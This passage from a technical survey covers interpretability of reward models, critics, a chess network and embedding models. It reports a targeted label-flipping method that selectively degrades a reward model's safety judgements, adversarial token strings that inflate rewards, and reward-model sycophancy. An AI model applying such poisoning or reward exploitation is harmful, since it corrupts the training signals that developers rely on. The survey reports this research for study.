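These features explained only part of the reward differences. Removing the top five URL features together didn't close the reward gap between the URL answers and the fact about Paris. Removing four features for thanks lowered the inflated rewards a lot, but in most versions of the test those rewards stayed above the plain answer's. Features for film titles and famous names seemed important in the dataset, but the researchers couldn't use them to write answers with higher rewards.

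The SAEs were also worse at late layers. At layer 20, the reconstruction error was very large relative to the variation in the hidden states, and the features were harder to interpret. This limits how useful $w \cdot d_i$ is, because it is most informative near the output.

### Would reading the examples do as well?

A commenter on the post objected that the study might not have needed SAEs. Developers already look at high-scoring answers, notice that they are longer or contain more thanks, and edit an answer to check whether the score changes. This procedure might have found the same biases.

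Riggs replied that features help suggest hypotheses and isolate an effect. Someone who shortens an answer to test for length bias may also remove punctuation that the model rewards, and an SAE can reveal this side effect. This argument is reasonable, but the study did not compare the two approaches.

Another commenter counted strings in the training data. Among pairs where only one answer contained "https://", people rejected that answer 940 times and preferred it 199 times. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The count would therefore have suggested the bias against URLs, but only a test on the model can show that the model learned it.

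### Using features to edit preference data

SAFER, a method from Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, uses features to find training pairs that teach a reward model about safety. The researchers trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the hidden states three-quarters of the way through each model. They gave every feature the score

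$$s_i = \frac{a_i^+ - a_i^-}{a_i^+ + a_i^- + C}$$

where $a_i^+$ and $a_i^-$ are the feature's total activation over the preferred and rejected answers. The constant $C$, the average of $a_i^+ + a_i^-$ over all features, keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. If the totals are 300 and 100 and $C$ is 100, the score is 0.4.

GPT-4o then read texts that activated the top features and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. The researchers kept 32 features with the highest rating. Using activation per token, they scored each pair of answers by how much more the preferred answer activated the "safe" features and how much less it activated the "unsafe" ones.

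To test these scores, Shi and colleagues swapped the preference labels on the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table shows accuracy on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench after they swapped 5% of labels.

| How the pairs were chosen | 1B: safety | 1B: chat | 3B: safety | 3B: chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels swapped | 92.3% | 89.4% | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| At random | 92.8% | 84.1% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
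| By difference in reward | 77.7% | 57.5% | 81.1% | 54.5% |
| By safety features | 71.8% | 91.3% | 75.1% | 90.5% |

Using the features to choose which labels to swap made it possible to damage safety without damaging chat. Swapping even 0.5% of labels, about 500 pairs, lowered the smaller model's safety accuracy to 83.1%. When GPT-4o-mini scored the pairs instead, swapping 5% left safety at 91.9% and lowered chat to 76.8%. This is relevant to the objection about reading examples, because the features worked better here than a language model that read the text. However, GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

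Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% in the smaller model and from 94.9% to 96.5% in the larger. Removing random pairs instead gave the smaller model between 91.2% and 93.0%, so its 1.9-point gain is not much larger than the variation between training runs.

SAFER scores features by how well they distinguish the two sets of answers, without using the reward. In a small additional test that did use the reward, multiplying one safety feature by 5 raised the rewards of 20 preferred answers in safety pairs by 1.04 on average, compared with 0.02 for 20 chat answers. The other 31 features may or may not have similar effects.

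### A reward built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoided indirect effects by changing the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, is built in these steps:

1. Train an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence.
2. Discard all later layers and the SAE's decoder.
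3. Add an output head with one weight per feature.
4. Train the remaining layers and the output head on preference data, with the SAE's encoder frozen.

The reward is then a sum over the features of the last token:

$$r = \sum_i f_i w_i$$

No layers come after the features, so $f_i w_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the reward. Changing a feature's weight affects only answers that activate that feature, so the result is predictable. When the researchers scaled up the weight of a safety feature, rewards for safe answers to safety prompts rose and other rewards barely changed.

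The largest version, which uses half the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model, scored 73.6 on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Skywork, the single-score model that Nadaf studied, scored 71.8, and GPT-4.1 scored 72.3. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. Training the SAE on all tokens instead of sentence endings gave 71.5. Zhang and colleagues did not test an ordinary one-number output head on the same middle layer, so the SAE's contribution to accuracy remains uncertain. But the results show that a reward model with this structure can be competitive.

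An exact sum is only as interpretable as its terms. The large version has about 65,000 features, and up to 192 are active on an answer, so a full explanation of one reward can have 192 parts. Each part also needs an accurate label.

### What the labels rest on

In both projects, GPT-4o wrote or rated the features' descriptions after reading texts that activated the features. The descriptions are therefore hypotheses about what the features detect. For SARM, the sign and size of a feature's weight separately show how the feature affects the reward.

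Some of SARM's published examples fit their labels poorly. A feature labelled "ethical considerations" (weight +0.0007) was active on a polite invitation to ask more questions. One labelled "derogatory and offensive" (weight −0.0008) was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar. One sentence about reusable code appears as an example for both a "calculations and programming" feature and a "general advice" feature.

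Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings of 500 random features with people's ratings. More than 80% of the ratings were identical, and none differed by more than 2 points. This shows that people and GPT-4o judge the same texts similarly, but both could miss what the texts have in common.

GPT-4o and a human both described one of SAFER's features as active on text that avoids violence and encourages respect, yet the paper lists it among the unsafe features. In one example, the rejected answer refuses to give tips for a video game, saying they would encourage violence. The feature may detect needless refusals, which people dislike for reasons other than safety.

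### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

A reward model doesn't output tokens, but it still takes them as input. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for the best and worst one-token answers. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave each token in the vocabulary as the answer, and ranked the tokens by reward. This takes about 128,000 evaluations for a Llama 3 model and 256,000 for a Gemma 2 model. The rewards are comparable because all the answers share a prompt.

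The researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Two from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma 2 ranked forms of "love" near the top, along with "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", a recently coined word for realising that strangers have lives as complex as one's own. The one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first and also ranked "life", "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

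The Gemma model's lowest-scoring tokens were mostly slurs and words for murder and sexual violence, while the Llama model's were mostly fragments of computer code. Both models also gave very low rewards to ordinary words for groups of people, the Gemma model to a word for Black people and the Llama model to words for gay people. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models learned to penalise the words themselves because such words appear more often in the rejected answers of safety training data.

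The researchers compared the models with people using a website where visitors choose between pairs of things that have Wikipedia pages. Five of the models ranked "Unconditional love" as the greatest of more than 7,000 items, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and ArmoRM ranked the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) averaged 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and people. Ignoring ties, two models therefore put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model agreed with people about 65% of the time. People ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models ranked it 6,591st on average. The site's visitors don't represent the general public, and they saw pictures that the models did not.

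Many models also gave common words higher rewards. Positive words tend to be common, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect then remained in two of the ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, in five when it asked for the greatest, and in eight when it asked for the worst.

Longer answers are too numerous to test one by one, so Christian and colleagues used gradients to choose promising token swaps and kept the ones that improved the score. On the "greatest thing" prompt, the Gemma model gave a top single-token answer a reward of about 4.6, while a three-token answer found this way, the word "LIFE" with formatting marks around it, got 9.4. Many of the best long answers were ungrammatical strings with emojis. A language model would rarely write such text without strong pressure from the reward, so these answers are better evidence of what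 training could exploit than of how the reward model ranks normal answers.

### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" suggested that a reward model keeps some of the preferences of the language model it came from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten reward models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. The test used 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and two lists of words from psychology. One list has agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals. The other has communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

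On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized and relative. Across full vocabularies, the Llama models' top ten tokens still included more communion words (3.7 on average) than agency words (2.3). The Gemma models' top ten included five communion words and no agency words.

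The base language models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, both before and after instruction training. The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as a reward. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from a starting model $\pi_1$ leads, in theory, to a model $\pi_2$ that satisfies $\pi_2(y \mid x) \propto \pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. Solving for the reward gives

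$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

Any two language models with the same vocabulary therefore define a reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In practice, the largest log-ratios come from very unlikely tokens. A token with probabilities of $10^{-12}$ and $10^{-9}$ has a log-ratio of 6.9, while one with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 0.69. Christian and colleagues multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which gives the second token a score of about 0.21 and the first a score near zero. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, "Freedom" had a higher score than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they compared.

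To see whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early, stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, and about 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to overcome most of it. A third model, built on Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

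These experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison of public models, because the base model was the main thing that varied. But they may overstate how persistent the bias is, because training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights could have preserved more of the base model. The tests also used single words, so they don't measure how much the bias affects the ranking of full answers.

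### Removing a bias direction

When researchers know what a reward model wrongly responds to, they can try to remove it without retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this for five reward models. For each bias, they calculated a difference of means from final hidden states, for instance between verbose and concise answers, and scaled it to length 1. They then removed this direction $p$ from each new hidden state:

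$$\tilde{h} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

For a linear output head, this is the same as changing the output direction:

$$w \cdot \tilde{h} = w \cdot h - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p) = \big(w - (w \cdot p)\,p\big) \cdot h$$

Suppose $w = (3, 1)$ and $p = (0, 1)$. Two answers with hidden states $(2, 4)$ and $(2.5, 1)$ have rewards of 10 and 8.5. Removing the part along $p$ changes the rewards to 6 and 7.5, so the second answer now scores higher. The rest of the network still computes the biased feature, but the part along $p$ no longer affects the reward.

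To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues compared correct answers to school mathematics problems with incorrect ones. The incorrect answers averaged about 180 words, the concise correct answers about 170, and the verbose correct answers about 480. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer before and after the removal. The Skywork models here are newer than the one Nadaf studied.

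| Model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa, an older model, couldn't tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length and preferred longer ones. The four newer models penalised length, perhaps because their developers had tried to remove a bias towards longer answers. Removing the direction helped three of them substantially.

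The researchers also removed a direction for expressions of doubt. Before the removal, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer made models prefer it to an incorrect one 22.6 percentage points less often. Afterwards, the drop was close to zero. Removing directions for the position of an answer in a list of options worked for some models but not others.

Removing the directions for length, position and doubt together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The AllenAI model lost the most, 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly reduce quality, but their statistical test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the difference between the top five models on the benchmark. In a test closer to practical use, each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems. Removing the length direction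 raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Removing the directions also has drawbacks that accuracy doesn't measure. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing all three cut the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected answers from 10.7 to 5.5, which would change the updates in reinforcement learning unless developers rescaled the rewards. The models also lost some of their justified preference for direct answers. On questions from the knowledge test MMLU that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, it preferred the plain correct answer to the version that expressed doubt 99.7% of the time before the removal and 65.4% afterward.

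Other researchers suppress SAE features instead of an average direction. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers with the same content in different formats to find features that respond to formatting, then suppresses those features while the reward model runs. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses features to detect and reduce changes in score when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. Neither method changes the reward model's weights.

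Excessive agreement with the user was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues added a suggested answer to questions whose answers the models could otherwise rank correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the models preferred it 24% to 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. Apparently, a single direction represents both kinds of agreement, so removing it affects both.

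## Value heads and critics

A reward model scores a finished answer, while a value head predicts the reward at every step as the policy writes. If a whole model makes this prediction, it is called a critic. Researchers have examined the value heads of game-playing networks in some detail, but they know much less about the critics that developers use to train language models.

### Forecasts and their errors

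For a language model, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the first $t$ tokens of the answer. If the reward comes only at the end, the value of that state is the average reward that the policy $\pi$ would earn by continuing from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r \mid s_t\right]$$

Value is defined relative to a policy, so the same text can have different correct values for different models. Suppose an unfinished solution to a math problem contains a mistake, and the reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that usually catches its mistakes might still succeed 90% of the time, and a weaker model 20% of the time. The correct value of the unfinished solution would then be 0.9 for the first model and 0.2 for the second.

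The temporal-difference error compares two successive forecasts:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at this step, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually 1 or slightly less, that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a critic's forecast is 0.6 for the problem alone, 0.7 after the first step, 0.3 after the second and 0.3 after the third. The answer is wrong, so the final reward is 0. The errors are +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.3, which add up to −0.6, the final reward minus the first forecast. The largest error occurs at the second step.

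If a critic's values are exactly right, its errors average zero from every state, because the values already account for everything predictable. Errors that tend to be negative after a recognisable kind of step show that the critic overestimated the value before that step.

A critic's values can be accurate for the policy and still reveal little about the quality of the text. A mistake that the policy reliably corrects barely lowers the value, and a good step that the policy was certain to take doesn't raise it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* that a model may correctly notice an error in its own reasoning, which reveals that it is less likely to succeed. The value should then fall even though the step is correct.

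The level of a value is also hard to interpret because it depends on the difficulty of the problem, the skill of the policy and any constant that the reward model adds for that prompt. A change between two steps of the same text removes most of this. With a linear value head, and normalisation aside, the change is

$$v_{t+1} - v_t = w_v \cdot (h_{t+1} - h_t)$$

so direct attribution applies to it, and the researcher doesn't have to find a second answer for comparison.

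Even changes in value can mislead when the reward includes a penalty. Critics for language models usually predict the return after subtracting a penalty at each token for moving away from a reference model, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Suppose the expected score is 2 throughout and the penalty is 0.001 per token over 500 tokens. The value climbs from 1.5 to 2, although the expected quality never changes. The temporal-difference error includes each penalty in $r_t$, so it stays at zero and is safer to interpret than the raw change in value.

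### The value function of a game agent

OpenAI's 2020 study *Understanding RL Vision* used this approach on CoinRun, a video game where the agent must dodge obstacles to reach a coin. One image-processing network produced both a policy and a value. The coin was the only reward, so the value was the probability of completing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

The researchers attributed the value to a hidden layer and grouped that layer's channels into directions, several of which each responded to one type of object. To find faults, they looked for steps where a weighted sum of temporal-difference errors was unusually high or low. At one step, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Each error lasted a single frame and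 didn't affect the agent's behaviour.

The researchers then edited the weights to make the agent blind to buzzsaws. The agent hit buzzsaws in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while other failures hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit them in 32.20% of levels, so the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution had missed.

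The study also trained agents on only 100 levels. Their predicted value rose smoothly through each level, and the attributions pointed to irrelevant background objects. The researchers suspect that the network had memorised how many steps remained, which could make its predictions accurate on familiar levels without depending on coins or buzzsaws. It completed more than 99.9% of its training levels but fewer than 65% of new ones.

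### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is the strongest neural chess engine. Its network is a 15-layer transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. A policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and a value head on the same trunk gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. During play, the engine searches by trying moves the policy head favours and evaluating the resulting positions with the value head. The network learns from games the engine plays against itself. The policy head learns to match how often the search visited each move, and the value head learns to predict the result of the game.

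In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the search. They used puzzles with a single winning line, and made a slightly altered version of each board that strongly affected Leela's choice but not a weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination square of the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

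An attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe that predicted the third move with 92% accuracy. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The mechanism varied with the type of position. The layer-12 attention head mattered most when the opponent's reply captured the piece that had just moved, as it does in most of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used.

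### A lens for a different residual stream

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, wanted to see which move the network would choose at each layer. The ordinary lens doesn't work on Leela. Most current language models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each block and add the block's result to the original. Leela normalises the sum itself:

$$h \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}\left(\alpha h + f(h)\right)$$

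where $f$ is an attention block or an MLP and $\alpha$ is a constant. A hidden state taken after layer 5 (counting from zero) has yet to pass through 18 of these normalisations. Each one multiplies every coordinate by a learned gain, and a gain of just 1.1, applied 18 times, makes a coordinate 5.6 times larger.

Sandmann and colleagues started from another way to describe the ordinary lens: it gives the output the model would produce if every later block wrote zero. This rule carries over to Leela in four steps:

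1. Run the network normally up to the chosen layer.
2. Set the outputs of all later attention blocks and MLPs to zero, but keep the normalisations and their gains, and recompute their means and divisors.
3. Leave out the constants that those normalisations would add.
4. Apply the policy head to all 64 squares.

The last step requires every square because a move's logit is the dot product of a vector for the square it leaves and a vector for the square it reaches. The third step is optional, and keeping the constants changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. A tuned lens, which is trained to reproduce the final output, would tend to hide cases where an earlier layer's top move differs from the final layer's.

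The researchers tested the lens by having the layers play chess against one another. The table gives the layers' Elo ratings. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to win about 91% of the available points.

| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (final output) | 2268 |

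Playing strength hardly changes in the middle layers and then rises steeply. The steady order is good evidence that the lens returns meaningful moves. The low ratings in the middle are harder to interpret, because those layers may contain useful information in a form that the policy head can't read yet.

### Solutions found and then overridden

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if an intermediate layer ranks the correct move first but the final layer does not. They collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, along with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. In 63.4%, the correct move still ranks first just before the last MLP, which then demotes it.

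With 15 earlier readings for each puzzle, some would contain the right move by luck. But patching showed signs of look-ahead in 85.9% of the forgotten puzzles that the researchers could test this way. They also cut the one link in the layer-12 attention head that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Among puzzles with look-ahead where the correct move ranked first at the second-last layer, cutting this link knocked that move out of first place in 29.9% of cases. Cutting the head's other 4,095 links together had the same effect in 9.8% of cases.

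The training objective doesn't explain the override either. The search, run with its training settings, put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to prefer safe play. They used formulas from the chess engine Stockfish to calculate how each layer's choice of moves would change quantities such as king safety. Late layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. They then computed the gradient of such a preference on ordinary positions and steered the model against it. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

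This supports their explanation, but the steering did more than recover moves that earlier layers had found. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, and it solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so steering towards aggression could produce the right move even where caution had not removed it. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how the network implements its preference for safety.

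### Two output heads on one trunk

The value head seems more accurate than the policy head on forgotten puzzles. In 97.0% of them, it gives a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the one after the policy head's choice.

The two output heads seem to contradict each other because they receive different inputs. The policy head receives the puzzle, while the value head receives the board after each of the two moves. The value head gives an average win probability of 21.6% on the puzzle itself and 75.6% after the correct move.

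Sandmann and colleagues checked whether these numbers fit together using the Bellman equation. With all values from the same player's point of view, it says that a position's value is the average of the values one move later, weighted by the probability of each move:

$$V(s) = \sum_m \pi(m \mid s)\, V(s \to m)$$

For the win probability, the right-hand side was 23.0%, close to the direct forecast of 21.6%. The policy head gives the correct move an average probability of 16.9%, and this move alone contributes 12.8 of the 23.0 percentage points. The value head's forecast is therefore consistent with play by someone who usually misses the win.

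But the value head was trained on games played with search, and the search rarely misses these wins. If a player chose the correct move 93.1% of the time and then won 75.6% of those games, the forecast should be at least 70%. The value head's forecast is too low by this standard, so it errs in the same direction as the policy head. Agreement between output heads that share a trunk is weak evidence that either is right, since one fault in the trunk can cause errors in both.

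A policy head ranks actions and a value head rates a state, so the two can't directly contradict each other on a single input. To check whether they agree, a researcher has to compare the values of the states that follow each action. In Leela, this comparison helps to locate the fault. The value head rates the position as winning once the winning move has been played, so the network's failure is in not selecting that move beforehand.

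The same comparison could find failures without an answer key. A researcher would apply the value head after each candidate action and flag cases where an unlikely action leads to a much higher value. The value head may be wrong, so the flagged cases need an independent check. In chess, search provides that check, and with enough search Leela does recover forgotten puzzles. Applying the lens to the value head could show whether a forecast of the win also appears in the middle layers and then disappears.

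### Value information in language models

A language model doesn't need a critic after training, but its hidden states may contain a forecast of its success. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for this forecast with a value probe, a small network they added after training. Their results therefore concern information in the language model, not how a trained critic works.

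The probe takes the hidden state at one layer, passes it through 1,024 intermediate units and returns one number. Xu and colleagues let the language model answer problems, gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and trained the probe to minimise the sum of squared temporal-difference errors. They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe's accuracy barely fell even when less than 1% of the coordinates remained. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons, by analogy with neurons that represent value in the brain.

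The value probe's accuracy was measured by AUROC, the chance that a random problem the model gets right scores above a random one it gets wrong. Before the model had written any of its answer, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks, using the best pruning level for each. A linear probe on the whole hidden state scored 0.60, and question length alone scored 0.62. At the end of the answer, the value probe's AUROC was mostly above 0.8 on a separate set of mathematics problems. A few coordinates are therefore enough for a forecast, though the discarded ones may contain the same information.

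To test whether the model needs these coordinates, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The unmodified model scored 75.2%.

| Coordinates set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% for the value probe | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% | 20.3% |
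| Random 1% | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 74.6% |
| Top 1% for a probe that predicts the next token | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |
| Top 1% by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8% | 48.2% | 67.0% | 73.4% | 65.8% |

As a further control, Xu and colleagues tested factual recall after zeroing the coordinates in layer 2. Accuracy on the school mathematics set GSM8K fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, but accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. They take this as a sign that the coordinates may be specific to reward.

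Length could also explain the difference. A mathematical solution can run to hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer may take only a few. If the damage gave each token a 0.3% chance of containing a fatal error, about 41% of 300-token solutions would avoid one, compared with 98.5% of five-token answers. A fairer control would be a long task that doesn't depend on estimating the chance of success, such as copying a long text.

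Xu and colleagues call the interventions preliminary and name two confounds. The selected coordinates may change when the probe trains on different answers, and they may overlap with coordinates that have very large activations. The overlap is the more serious problem. If a hidden state has 3,584 coordinates, one of size 100 and the rest of size 1, setting the large one to zero roughly halves the vector's length, so the next normalisation nearly doubles the others. Zeroing a random 1% of coordinates would usually miss the large one and do little damage.

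The evidence on this confound is mixed. Zeroing only the coordinates with massive activations in layer 2 left MATH500 accuracy at 76.0%, so they can't account for the fall to 37.0% there. But the researchers ran this control only in layer 2, and the largest fall was in layer 5. Zeroing a set of "rogue dimensions", which dominate comparisons between hidden states, did lower accuracy, to 65.8%. However, the value probe's top coordinates barely overlapped with the next-token probe's, which would be unexpected if the method simply picked large activations. Zeroing random sets of coordinates matched for activation size, in every layer tested, would be a more decisive control. Xu and colleagues say an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results.

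The coordinates seem to predate reinforcement learning. Each of two versions of Qwen trained with reinforcement learning shared about 44% of its top 1% of coordinates with the original model, compared with 1% expected by chance. The forecast still depends on the policy, and Xu and colleagues note that a probe may need retraining when the policy changes substantially.

A second probe predicts the temporal-difference errors themselves. To obtain its targets, the researchers sampled several completions from the end of each paragraph of a solution and used the share of correct answers as the value. The probe's predictions had a modest rank correlation with the measured errors, averaging 0.28 across layers. Using them to choose among four candidate paragraphs at each step still gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on MATH500 for three models, compared with 66.1% for a random choice. Demircan, Saanum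 and colleagues (2025) also found signs of temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B as it solved reinforcement-learning tasks in its prompt (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*).

### Critics in language-model training

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a critic built as a value head on the policy model, while *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes one built as a separate copy of the model. A value head reads the policy's hidden states, as in Leela. A separate critic computes its own hidden states, so it may contain information that the policy lacks.

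Researchers know little about how value heads and critics arrive at their forecasts. Published work mostly measures how good the forecasts are, without tracing them to components or features. Wu and colleagues trained a critic on right-or-wrong rewards, so its output should estimate the probability of success. They found that its value at the last token was a strong measure of confidence, but this doesn't show how well the critic evaluates earlier steps.

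*TPPO* (2026) reports that standard critics fail to track how value changes from one state to the next. Training penalises the error in each of a critic's forecasts but has no separate term for the difference between neighbouring forecasts. If each forecast has an independent error of about 0.05, the difference between two has a typical error of about 0.07, which could easily exceed the real effect of a single token. The advice to read changes in value rather than levels therefore applies only to critics whose forecast changes have been tested and found accurate.

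Sampling completions provides such a test, but it takes a lot of compute. If the policy succeeds about half the time, 800 completions from each of two neighbouring states estimate the difference in value with a standard error of 0.025, just enough to detect a change of 5 percentage points. Xu and colleagues kept only changes larger than 30 points for their second probe.

The policy's own hidden states may provide forecasts with less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) recovered value information from them across several domains and model sizes, and used it in training in place of a separate critic. *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a small policy to choose which SAE features to amplify, tracks its critic's value over the course of solving a math problem. It notes that popular training methods such as GRPO and DPO have no value function to examine, which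 may be one reason so few researchers have studied critics in language models.

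## Embedding models

Classifiers, reward models and value heads all have output directions, so researchers can project a hidden state onto them. An embedding model has none, since no coordinate of its output is a score for anything. The output gets its meaning from comparisons with other embeddings, so the number to explain is the similarity

$$s(x, y) = e(x) \cdot e(y)$$

where $e(x)$ and $e(y)$ are the embeddings of two texts.

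### A score with two inputs

If we fix the second text, $e(y)$ is an output direction for the first, and we can again use the tools for reward models. *Is Reasoning Always Useful?* (2026) does this for embedding models that write out their reasoning before producing an embedding. It fixes the embeddings of a correct and an incorrect search result, then calculates how much each token of the reasoning adds to the difference between their similarities to the query.

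However, the direction changes with every new $y$, and the result covers only one side of the match. If the query is "python care" and a document discusses both snakes and software, attribution to the query can show that "python" contributed a lot, but not whether it matched the snakes or the software. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) concludes that explanations of similarity have to assign credit to pairs of features, one from each text.

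For the last layer, this takes one line of algebra. If the model averages its final hidden states, $h_1, \dots, h_n$ for one text and $h'_1, \dots, h'_m$ for the other, then before any rescaling to length 1

$$e(x) \cdot e(y) = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} h_i \cdot h'_j$$

Each term belongs to one pair of tokens, and the terms add up exactly to the score. But by the last layer, attention has mixed information from the whole text into every position. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, found that 95% of the last-layer terms in their main model were positive, even in an example where the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of one sentence. One layer earlier, 38% were negative. To see mismatches, researchers need to assign the score to earlier layers, but the computation after those layers is nonlinear.

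### From gradients to a matrix of token pairs

Möller and colleagues started from integrated gradients, the method that Vast and colleagues used on cross-encoders. For an uninformative reference input $x_0$ and the real input $x$, the formula is

$$f(x) - f(x_0) = \sum_i (x - x_0)_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient on the straight line from $x_0$ to $x$. For $f(x) = x^2$ with $x_0 = 0$ and $x = 3$, the gradient at 3 is 6, and multiplying it by the input gives 18, twice the actual change in $f$ of 9. The average gradient along the line is 3, and multiplying that by the input gives 9.

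An embedding has many output coordinates, so we apply the formula to each of them. The average gradients then form a matrix, the integrated Jacobian $J_x$, and

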